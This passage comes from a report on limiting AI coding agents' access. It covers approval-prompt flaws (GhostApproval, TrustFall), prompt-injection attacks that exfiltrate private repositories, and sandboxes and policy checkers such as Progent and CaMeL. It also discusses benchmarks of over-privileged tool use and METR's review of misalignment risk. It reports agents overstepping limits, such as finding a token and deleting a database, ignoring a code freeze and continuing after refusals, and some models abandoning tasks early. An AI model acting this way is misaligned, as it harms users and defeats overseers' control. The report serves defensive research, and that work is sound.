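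Anthropic's 17% rests on about nine cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. Even so, it doesn't contradict the 81%, because Ji and colleagues chose deliberately ambiguous requests and warn against applying their figure to ordinary use. They also ran each request only once, used simulated systems and relied on a language model to judge most of the results, although its judgements agreed well with a person's in a sample of 50. They tested the April 2026 version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since strengthened.

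No developers took the test, so it can't show whether people would have done better. They might have, because the missing information was what the user meant, which the user knows. If the prompt shows that the agent is about to cancel a colleague's job, a developer who reads it can stop the agent. Manual approval is most useful for this kind of action, and Anthropic itself writes that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

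### GhostApproval

Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt is wrong. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, describes a flaw that the security company found in six coding assistants. A malicious project could make the assistant change a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's computer, in the worst case giving an outsider control of the machine. Some of the assistants asked for approval first, but their prompts named a harmless file inside the project.

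| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt naming the wrong file | Rejected the report, though current versions give a warning |
| Cursor | A prompt naming the wrong file | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt naming the wrong file | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | An "Undo" button after the change | Fixed |
| Windsurf | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons after the change | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |
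| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged the report, no fix yet |

In Claude Code, the model had correctly identified in its reasoning which file the edit would change, but the prompt left this out, so the one person who could refuse didn't see it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents said they check which file a request names, a sensible habit that would have misled them with these prompts.

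The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used the flaw in real attacks. It also notes that another security company, Adversa AI, published a similar finding in May, which suggests a weakness in how these products are generally built rather than one vendor's mistake.

Asking for approval after a change may be acceptable if the user can reverse it. A developer who rejects a bad edit to a project's code gets the old code back, and Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions similarly lets users undo them. But if a change gives an outsider access to the machine, the outsider may have used that access before the developer clicks "Reject". Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether an action can be undone and ask for further confirmation if it can't.

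### Does trusting a folder make the outcome the user's decision?

Anthropic told Wiz that the scenario "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attacks that a product undertakes to resist. Its reasoning was roughly this:

1. Before a session starts, the user has to confirm that they trust the folder.
2. The user then approved the edit.
3. A user who has done both is responsible for what the edit does.

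The first two premises are true of the case Wiz reported. Wiz objects to the third because consent means little if the prompt names the wrong file. It admits it has no definitive answer to how far a tool should protect users from a deceptive project, but points out that Amazon, Google and Cursor all treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it.

Anthropic's position has some merit. A malicious project can harm a developer in many ways that do not involve an assistant, such as through a build script the developer runs by hand. No tool can make it safe to work in a hostile folder, so a vendor has to draw a line somewhere, and a direct question about trust is a reasonable place to draw it.

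But if trusting the folder settled everything, Claude Code would not need to ask about the edit. The prompt must be there to catch what the user did not foresee when opening the project, and it can do so only if it names the right file. Claude Code also limits its trust in a project in other ways. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a project's own settings can't switch a session to auto mode or turn off its permission prompts.

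Developers also have to answer the trust dialog before they have looked at the project, and they often open an unfamiliar project to find out whether it is any good. In May 2026, Adversa AI published TrustFall, which showed that accepting this dialog in any of four command-line assistants let a malicious project start its own programs with the developer's permissions. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that Anthropic declined the TrustFall report on the same grounds, and that Adversa accepts where the boundary lies but disputes whether the dialog gives developers enough information about what they are agreeing to.

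Anthropic may be right that the developer is to blame, just as someone who signs a contract without reading it may be bound by it. Even so, the approval would not have been oversight, because the developer had no chance to refuse the change that was made. A company deciding how much to rely on approval prompts needs to know whether they stop harmful actions, which doesn't depend on who is to blame afterwards.

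The two companies also disagree about dates. Anthropic told Wiz that its warning about such edits shipped on 5 February in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* dates the warning to around the time Wiz published its findings. Wiz lists a later release, 2.1.42, as affected. If Anthropic and Wiz are both right, the warning had shipped but did not appear in Wiz's test.

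### What a refusal stops

Even when an informed, attentive user refuses a request in time, the agent can look for another way to reach the same result. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, during a debugging session. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

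When a user refuses an action, they often want the agent to look for another way. If a developer refuses to let an agent read a password file, the agent should find a solution that doesn't need the password. The developer may have meant that the agent should not use the password at all, but refusing one command doesn't cover every other way of getting it. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools should let users distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out a whole approach.

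The same problem arises when the classifier refuses an action. With each block, Anthropic tells the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the restriction. This instruction is again text in the agent's history, like the code freeze that Lemkin declared on Replit. Anthropic also has "hard denies" for a few categories of action, such as sending code or secrets to outside services, which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

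## Limiting an assistant's access to the task

When a user refuses one command, the agent's access doesn't change, so it can still reach the same result another way. If the agent lacks the permissions that result requires, the service rejects every attempt, even one the user approves.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated the principle of least privilege in 1975. Because an assistant's needs change with each request, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines least privilege for agents by the current task, with limits that change as the task evolves. A person or program then has to work out the right limits for each request.

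### The GitHub token and the next task

In Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example, a limit can be too wide for one request and too narrow for the next. Summarising one repository's issues takes two read-only tools, but the broad token gives access to about 40, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can reach.

An outsider can exploit access that an assistant has but doesn't need for its task. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs reported that a malicious instruction in a public repository could get an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A fine-grained token, which lets the developer choose individual repositories and permissions, would have prevented this if it allowed the agent only to read the public repository.

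But the developer's next requests may need more:

| Request | Access it needs | Does the narrow token cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the open issues in "webshop" | Read issues in "webshop" | Yes |
| Fix the failing build | Read and write code in "webshop" | No |
| Make the same repair in "payments" | Read and write code in "payments" | No |

GitHub enforces the limit reliably, but the developer has to create a new token or widen the old one twice in an afternoon. A single token for all three requests saves that work but gives the first request far more access than it needs. Parkinson and colleagues expect that users who are repeatedly asked for more access will grant broad increases so they can get on with their work.

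Sometimes no available token is narrow enough. Railway, for example, offered none that covered only domains. Even a well-chosen token sets only a coarse limit. A token for writing code in "webshop" can't confine the agent to the file that broke the build. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, and which object or recipient the agent may name in the call.

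A task may also have no single smallest set of permissions. Two sets can each be just enough for the task while allowing different operations. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found this for about 30–33% of the Microsoft Graph tasks it examined and 3.2% of the Google ones. Someone then has to decide which operations would do less harm if misused, which can't be determined by counting permissions.

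Access that expires quickly limits how long a mistake matters. *CreepScope* (2026) reports a test in which a model carried out an injected action using access left over from an earlier step. When the access expired after each step, the system denied the same action and the agent recovered. The test covered one model in one reproducible case. Expiry is also inconvenient for the user on long jobs, because someone or something has to renew the access.

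### Predicting what a request needs

A company can have software predict which permissions each request needs from its text, instead of asking the user to choose them. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, studied this using 600 requests from six departments of a fictional company, each labeled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100.

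Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9% of the access, weighted by risk, that an assistant would have if it were granted all 15 permissions every time. Adding the prediction raised this to 84.4%, but left 23% of the test tasks without at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks short of a permission while keeping its predictions precise, and no version met both conditions.

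The 84.4% figure also makes the method look better than it is, because removing a needed permission counts as a gain. A system that refused everything would score 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5, given only six examples, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small model at the same settings. But it granted an unnecessary permission in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the small model. A company choosing between them has to decide whether it prefers more interruptions or more excess privilege.

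### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts the place where the agent works, so it needs no prediction for each request. The operating system or cloud provider enforces it. Goel, whose small test with GPT-5.1 showed how readily an agent follows planted instructions, also tried simple protections, with ten runs for each:

| Protection | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after | Task success before and after |
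|---|---|---|---|
| Removing secrets from the agent's environment | 100% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Allowing only the tools on a list | 40% | 0% | 70%, 60% |
| Filtering injected instructions out of files | 90% | 50% | 100%, 100% |

Removing the secrets had no downside here because the task didn't need them. The filter was less effective because the planted instructions were mixed in with text the agent had to read, and it made the runs much slower. The drop from 70% to 60% amounts to one more failed task in ten runs.

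A limit on an agent is only as strong as the separation between the agent and whatever enforces the limit. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with ordinary computer users. An operating system enforces limits on those users instead of relying on them to follow the rules. The study examined four open-source assistants similar to OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on the user's machine and can install new abilities. In all four, the software that restricted access to files ran with the same privileges as the software that processed incoming text. Several protections failed even against a modest attacker. The study left out coding assistants, whose makers control the working environment more tightly.

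For the failing build, a sandbox on the developer's laptop can keep the agent away from other projects and stored passwords. But the agent needs network access and a credential to push its repair to GitHub. If that credential is a token with broad permissions, the sandbox doesn't limit what the agent can do with it on GitHub.

### Rules checked outside the model

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, placed a check between the agent and its tools. Progent keeps a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and ordinary software compares every tool call with the list. A call that matches no rule fails. For the build, the rules might develop like this:

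```
Start:
  allow read_build_log  if repo = "webshop"

After the log shows where the fault is:
  allow read_file       if repo = "webshop"
  allow write_file      if repo = "webshop"
                        and path = "src/invoice.py"
```

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as results arrive. Outsiders may have written some of those results, so Progent doesn't trust the model to widen the rules. An SMT solver, a program that settles logical questions by calculation, compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

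A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones did not. Any other change needs approval. Suppose an injected line in the build log persuades the model to add a rule for emailing the code to a stranger. The solver still classifies the change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with simulated banking, travel, chat and office tools, in which attackers plant instructions in the data. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, with no notable drop in completed tasks. Users needed to approve 6% of rule changes. AgentDojo tasks average about 3.5 tool calls, so if the rules changed after every call, a user would see roughly one approval request every five tasks (3.5 × 0.06 ≈ 0.2), few enough to make approval fatigue less likely.

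In the main test, however, software imitated a careless user by approving every expansion, so the solver's guarantee can't explain the 1.0%. The protection came from starting with narrow rules and from a model that mostly didn't propose harmful ones. When a person reviewed the first rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded, but a reviewer in a security test has more reason to read carefully than someone in a hurry to fix a build.

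Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose a framework for companies that treats delegation as a contract with conditions, rather than a token whose contents are fixed when it is issued. An employee could let an agent read her mailbox only from inside the company network, or edit proposals but not budgets. When one agent passes work to another, the second gets a narrower scope. The authorisation system checks these conditions at each request, in addition to the company's existing access rules, so the company doesn't have to rewrite those rules.

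Someone still has to write the conditions, and an agent can misuse any access the conditions allow. Ibrahim and Li proved that their rules combine correctly with existing ones and measured, on artificial data, how much delay the checks add. They did not run agents on real tasks, so their results don't show how many tasks the limits would stop.

### Tasks that no longer finish

AgentDojo records what an agent did during a run, so a protection looks good if the agent never attempted the dangerous call. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead tested each protection on calls the agent could have made. In one task, a landlord's notice raises the rent, and the agent has to change the standing order to 1,200. Progent allowed that change but also allowed a change to 0.01. CaMeL, a design that fixes the agent's program before the agent reads any outside data, refused even the correct change.

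The table gives results on 97 tasks when Claude Sonnet 5 made the access decisions or wrote the rules. Permission Assistant predicts whether the user would allow a call, and AC4A writes one set of permissions per task. The second column is the share of unneeded calls that each protection allowed, weighted by the harm they could do.

| Protection | Excess access left open | Tasks finished without protection | Tasks finished with it |
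|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

The first four are too close on excess access to rank, since their margins of error overlap, but they differ greatly in usefulness. Progent and AC4A left almost the same amount of excess access open, yet Progent lost no tasks overall, while AC4A lost more than a third of those the agent could otherwise finish. Being less useful therefore doesn't imply better security. Auto mode's 30.1% comes from a smaller set of calls than the other figures. For comparison, allowing the right tools with any arguments left 35.5% open.

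AgentDojo's tasks suit protections that fix the agent's plan in advance. Only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan because of something it finds, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). All 60 tasks in the paper's own benchmark require this, and 20 of them centre on GitHub. The benchmark also includes helpful instructions in the material the agent reads, such as a request to log in before paying, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring everything outsiders write.

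| Protection, with GPT-4o as the agent | Tasks finished, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| DRIFT, a plan with later adjustments | 30% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL's perfect security on these tasks has no practical value, because an agent that finishes no work is also hard to misuse. Li and colleagues attribute Progent's losses to small errors in its rules, which accumulate over long tasks until they block almost every useful tool. A simpler cause may be that rule updates were switched off. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), the released software for running Progent on AgentDyn leaves them off by default. If Li and colleagues used that default, their version of Progent could never widen its first rules. GPT-4o's age may be another factor, but Progent also cut the share of tasks finished by the stronger Gemini 2.5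 Pro from 52% to 25%.

In contrast, Millstone and Akidau (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, reported gains with a policy layer from their employer, the data company Redpanda. In tests with four models and simulated versions of ServiceNow and Jira, a program for tracking work, the share of tasks that agents completed both safely and usefully rose by 21.8 percentage points. An unsafe success counts as a failure, so this share can rise even if the agents finish no more work. The tests excluded controls on changes to production systems and lasting human approval, which are likely to interrupt users most.

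### The Rule of Two

Every design so far limits individual permissions, but some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) advises developers to let an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that an outsider may have written.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

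Meta presents the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably recognise and refuse prompt injection. The rule adapts Willison's "lethal trifecta" but widens the last property from sending data out to making any change, so it also covers cases where an outsider gets an assistant to alter a supplier's bank details. The developer who configures the agent has to enforce the rule. If a job needs all three properties, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent.

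To answer a supplier, Dana's copilot has to read the supplier's email, search her mailbox and send a reply. Her company could restrict it to emails from trusted senders, but then it couldn't answer new suppliers. Without access to her mailbox, it couldn't see earlier correspondence. Dana could instead approve every message, but the safeguard would again depend on her attention.

The rule also doesn't address ordinary mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. It allows an agent that reads only its own company's files to change production systems, so an agent like the one at PocketOS could follow the rule and still delete the database.

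Banning a pair of permissions before an assistant tries to use both blocks harmless work. Noyan tested fixed bans on pairs such as reading uploaded files and making web requests, as a safeguard for when an attacker has got round the prediction of which permissions each task needs. The bans stopped 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data analysis. Of the 57 tasks that failed, 56 would never have used both permissions. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when the agent tries to use it after the first, but has not tested this.

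Meta similarly allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, the agent could browse the web, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a proposal they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with little access, can acquire more at a price, and automatically loses the extra access. The proposal includes no test results, and the figures below come from a worked example with values the researchers chose to illustrate the mechanism.

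The **baseline** is the access the agent always holds, which in the example is reading issues in two public repositories. The **envelope** is the most access it can obtain unless its owner changes the policy, here reading and writing code in 50 repositories and opening pull requests. The **ceiling** lists what the agent may never hold, whatever it is willing to pay. In the example, this includes the power to delete repositories and having all three Rule of Two properties at once.

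Access above the baseline is granted temporarily. Parkinson and colleagues suggest giving each kind of access a weight w (1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration) and limiting each grant to 60/w minutes. A grant could therefore last up to an hour for reading, 20 minutes for writing and just under seven minutes for administration.

While the agent holds extra access, it spends from a budget that refills over time. The price rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If φ is the share of that combination already held, the price is multiplied by

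s = 1 / (1 − φ)

For the Rule of Two, this gives:

| Properties held | φ | s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One of three | 1/3 | 1 / (2/3) = 1.5 |
| Two of three | 2/3 | 1 / (1/3) = 3 |
| All three | 1 | No finite value, so the request fails |

The same read permission therefore counts twice as much with two properties as with one. A property stays with the session even after the permission expires or the agent gives it back, because whatever the agent read is still in its history.

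The developer now asks the agent to repair the build. The agent has access to public issues, which count as untrusted input, so s is 1.5 and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Write access to a public repository also lets the agent act externally, which raises s to 3. Reading and writing together then use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 14 with a small addition for repeated requests. If the agent reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for six minutes and gives them up, it uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units of its 600-unit budget. Requesting both at the start and holding them for 20 minutes would use 240.

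In the other half of the example, an injected instruction in an issue tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository after another, and the surcharge makes each request use more of the budget, which can't support a ninth repository after the first eight. The ceiling blocks the agent's request to open a public pull request, since that would complete the forbidden combination. The owner sees a single request for 22 private repositories while the agent is summarizing an issue, which is much easier to judge than 22 separate prompts. Ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses the eight repositories it holds.

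The issuer, a program that grants and withdraws credentials, enforces all this. The limits hold even if the model ignores the prices, provided every route to the company's systems passes through the issuer. A forgotten token in a project file, like the one at PocketOS, would be outside its control. Charging by the minute also does little to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds. Parkinson and colleagues would apply the ceiling to access whose misuse can't be undone, or require approval for each use.

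The budget would also get in the way of honest users. A developer who wants to move private code into a public repository may reach the limit and need an exception from the owner. A prompt-injected agent could also use up the whole budget and halt legitimate work, and a budget set too low would do the same without any attacker.

The proposal also assumes that an agent will choose less privileged access if it can see how each option is rated. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested part of this assumption on the 544 simulated tasks that Yang and colleagues had used, where both narrow and broad tools can do the job. They added a note to each tool's description, such as "Privilege: administer, cost 8/10", but did not enforce any limits.

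Seven of the eight models were then less likely to use a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. Qwen3.5-397B did so in 19.1% of tasks, down from 38.4%. An irrelevant note about response times had no such effect on any model. But the notes mostly delayed the use of broad tools. Qwen3.5-397B still used one at some point in 73.0% of tasks, compared with 77.2% without the notes. Adding an instruction to prefer narrow tools and retry them lowered this to 39.3%. The prices in this test never changed and no budget could run out, so the test doesn't show whether an enforced budget would work better.

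Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a broad tool in any version of the test, but without notes or instruction it finished only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each narrow tool once, got a temporary error each time, and reported that it had failed, though a second attempt with any of them would have worked. With the instruction, which told it to retry, it finished 32.0%.

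## How the risk is assessed

A company that has narrowed an assistant's access still has to judge how much risk remains. Most methods for this come from older kinds of security and privacy work, so they measure some parts of the problem well and miss others.

### Vulnerability scores

Security teams usually rank software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. A formula calculates the score from a scorer's answers to eight questions. These cover where the attacker has to be, how difficult the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand, whether a victim has to do something, whether the harm spreads beyond the flawed component, and how badly the flaw damages confidentiality, integrity and availability.

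SearchLeak let an attacker extract data through Copilot after one click by the victim. Microsoft scored the flaw 6.5 but also labelled it "critical", while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026).

In version 3.1 of CVSS, the formula for a flaw whose harm stays within one component is

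impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

and the score is their sum, rounded up to one decimal place. C, I and A stand for the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. AV is where the attack comes from, AC its difficulty, PR the privileges the attacker needs and UI the victim's part in it. Each answer has a fixed value. A flaw that exposes data but can't change or delete any has C = 0.56 and I = A = 0, so its impact is 3.60.

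The security company Positive Technologies lists the ratings behind the 7.5 score in its entry *PT-2026-46401* (2026). It rates the attack as easy (AC = 0.77) and possible over the network (AV = 0.85), with no account (PR = 0.85) and no action by the victim (UI = 0.85). These values give an exploitability of 3.89. Adding the impact brings the sum to 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. But the victim did have to click a link. With UI at 0.62, the value for an attack that needs the victim's help, the sum is 6.43 and the score is 6.5.

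The click therefore probably explains the disagreement, and if so, Microsoft's lower score is the more accurate one. Requiring the attacker to have an ordinary account would also give 6.5, but SearchLeak needed no account. A scorer could also argue that the harm spread from Copilot to the mail and files of other services, which would give different numbers again:

| | Harm stays in one component | Harm spreads to others |
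|---|---|---|
| Victim has to click | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Victim does nothing | 7.5 | 8.6 |

None of these is "critical" on the CVSS scale, where "critical" starts at 9.0. Microsoft's label comes from its own rating system. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists an earlier Copilot flaw with the same combination, a 7.5 and the label "critical". The two systems are easy to mix up, and TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported that Microsoft had rated SearchLeak "10/10 critical", which matches neither score.

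The basic CVSS score doesn't reflect how much data the victim can access, which matters more than the disagreement over a point. CVSS rates damage to confidentiality only as none, low or high. SearchLeak exposed whatever the victim could open, which is very little for a new intern and a great deal for a finance director, but the basic score is the same for both. A company can adjust for this by rating how much confidentiality matters to it. With the click counted, SearchLeak then scores from 4.7 where confidentiality matters least to 8.3 where it matters most.

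The basic score also doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. For EchoLeak, the US cybersecurity agency CISA found no exploitation, considered the attack automatable and rated its technical impact as total, according to the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Another system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, which STAR Labs' entry lists as 0.7% for the earlier Copilot flaw. Both methods assess attacks, so neither covers an assistant that does damage by itself.

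PocketOS has no score for a more basic reason. CVSS rates vulnerabilities, and Railway's service worked as designed when it received a valid token and a valid request to delete a volume. Scoring it anyway would give 6.5, the same as Microsoft's score for SearchLeak. The attack comes over the network and is easy, the attacker needs high privileges because the token covered the whole account, and the damage to integrity and availability is high. But the same answers describe any cloud service whose administrators can delete data, so the score would not reflect anything specific to PocketOS.

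Railway's broad tokens can reasonably be criticised as a design flaw, since users could not create one limited to domains, but a flaw gets a score only after somebody accepts it as a vulnerability. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the misleading prompts in GhostApproval as vulnerabilities, but Anthropic did not. A company that assesses its assistants by counting high-scoring flaws will therefore miss cases in which the vendor regards the behaviour as intended.

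### Checklists and official guidance

OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common web security flaws, covers such cases better because its categories don't depend on a bug. Its 2025 list for applications built on language models includes "excessive agency", in which a model's mistaken or manipulated output leads to a damaging action. OWASP gives three causes, and each of them fits a case from the earlier sections:

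| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | An assistant that has to summarise issues has about 40 GitHub tools |
| Excessive permissions | A token that PocketOS created for domains can delete volumes |
| Excessive autonomy | Copilot Cowork sends messages to its own user without asking |

A later OWASP list for agents adds the category "identity and privilege abuse". It covers inherited credentials and the confused deputy problem, so it includes agents that run on their builder's access.

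These categories help assessors remember to ask about each type of problem, but they are much less useful for deciding what to fix, because almost every assistant has some excess permission. One request on GitHub needs only two of about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, so an assessor would have to tick "excessive permissions" for nearly every developer in the company.

Some recommendations are also easy to satisfy on paper. Parkinson and colleagues note that industry guidance advises giving each agent its own identity and a specific scope. A company could register an identity for its coding assistant and record the recommendation as met, even though the assistant can still use the developer's stored login.

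In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a broader framework for managing AI risk, with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary and older than the products discussed here, and it mostly helps a company decide who is responsible for which questions. It contains no test that would have revealed the token in an unrelated PocketOS file.

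### Privacy assessments

European data protection law requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The organisation describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to address them.

SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutions, commissioned a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of Microsoft 365 Copilot. In December 2024 it advised its members not to use the product for now. It was concerned, among other things, that Microsoft was not clear enough about the personal data it collected on Copilot's users, and that answers could contain wrong information about people. After Microsoft made changes, a revised assessment in September 2025 no longer found high risks, but some medium ones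 remained and SURF still advised caution.

A joint assessment has practical advantages because a single university could hardly examine what data Microsoft's software sends back to the company, and would have little chance of getting Microsoft to change it. But an assessment of the product can't cover risks that depend on each university's own permissions. Two universities can rely on the same DPIA while one of them has a folder of staff appraisals that every student can open, so each has to check its own permissions.

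A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) covers risks to people whose data is involved, so it does not cover an assistant deleting source code that contains no personal data. Privacy can also conflict with attribution. To find out whether an employee or an assistant sent an email, an investigator needs detailed records of who asked for what, kept for months. A privacy assessor may count those same records as a risk to the employees.

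### Tests of what models choose

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues measures how an assistant behaves when it has more access than it needs, which neither a score nor a data protection impact assessment does. Of the 11 models tested, 6 used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks before trying every narrow one.

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues reran the same tasks before testing the effect of privilege labels. Seven models appeared in both studies. The first two columns of numbers show how often each model used a broad tool too early, and the last shows how often it used one at any point in the rerun.

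| Model | Too early, original | Too early, rerun | At any point, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

Four of these seven models were above 30% in the original and only two in the rerun. The rerun differed in the order of the tools and in how the models ran, and Parkinson and colleagues treat the comparison as indicative only. The larger models ranked in much the same order both times, so the benchmark seems better at ranking models than at estimating a rate that a company could use in a calculation. Llama's rank was not consistent, and in the rerun the model often responded to an error by calling a tool that did not exist.

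The last column shows a bigger weakness in the benchmark, which stops counting a broad tool as excessive once the model has tried all three narrow ones. The broad tool is still unnecessary at that point, because each narrow tool fails only on its first call and would work on the second. Kimi K2.5 ended up using a broad tool in 87.3% of tasks, although its score of 18.0% suggests it is fairly careful.

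Without help, Qwen3.5-397B tried to publish an article with one narrow tool, got an error and switched to a broad one. When the tool descriptions stated each tool's privilege, it tried all three narrow tools, got an error from each and then used the same broad tool, a use the benchmark no longer counts. It repeated its first call only with an added instruction to prefer narrow tools, and the repeated call succeeded.

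The rate also depends heavily on the errors that the benchmark builds in. When every tool worked at once, Qwen3-8B used a broad one in only 8.1% of tasks. If a company's narrow tools failed in this way in one task out of 20, a rough estimate for the same model would be

0.95 × 8.1% + 0.05 × 56.6% ≈ 10.5%

which is far below the headline figure. A company with an unreliable internal service would be closer to the headline. It could lower its risk by repairing that service, without touching the model or its permissions.

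An average can also hide differences between kinds of excess permission. Yang and colleagues sorted their tasks by what makes the broad tool dangerous. Qwen3.5-397B chose tools that bypass a safeguard in 45.7% of the relevant tasks, but chose tools that affect more users or systems than necessary in only 13.1%. Most of the other models were also less likely to widen the scope of an action than to use administrator rights or skip a check. A company should therefore look at the results for the type of tool it has.

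General safety training isn't enough to prevent the use of excess permissions. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with an existing method for refusing harmful requests. Its score for harmful behaviour on another test fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its early use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because changing a colleague's manager in the personnel system isn't harmful in itself. The model has to identify a direct edit of the database as a needlessly powerful way to make the change.

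*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark that tests agents without any attacker, describes two lines of reasoning that lead models to use more privilege than they need. When a request covers several targets, they tend to choose one tool that reaches all of them instead of using a narrow tool several times. When a narrow tool lacks an optional feature, they treat that as a reason to use a more powerful tool that has it. Yang and colleagues' tasks would rarely reveal the second habit, because their reviewers removed tasks in which a narrow tool was not enough.

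All these tests give the model a fixed list of simulated tools. The PocketOS agent got its access by searching for a token, which a model can't do if it can call only six functions.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers can watch their models work on real tasks, which gives them evidence that no benchmark offers. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, the possibility that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concludes that the risk is low, based on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. The report assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and an appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of its models.

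METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version gave them a worse impression of its monitoring than the public evidence did.

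This judgement also matters to companies that use the models. If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, a better model could raise the risk even if the safeguards stay the same. However, the review is about catastrophic harm, and mostly about use inside Anthropic, so a finding of low risk does not rule out an assistant occasionally deleting a customer's database.

METR describes the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and remove passages. According to METR, Anthropic removed nothing, and the changes it asked for did not affect the conclusions.

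Anthropic has since loosened these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic has given up its right to block what METR publishes about its risks and incidents. Anthropic can still ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks.

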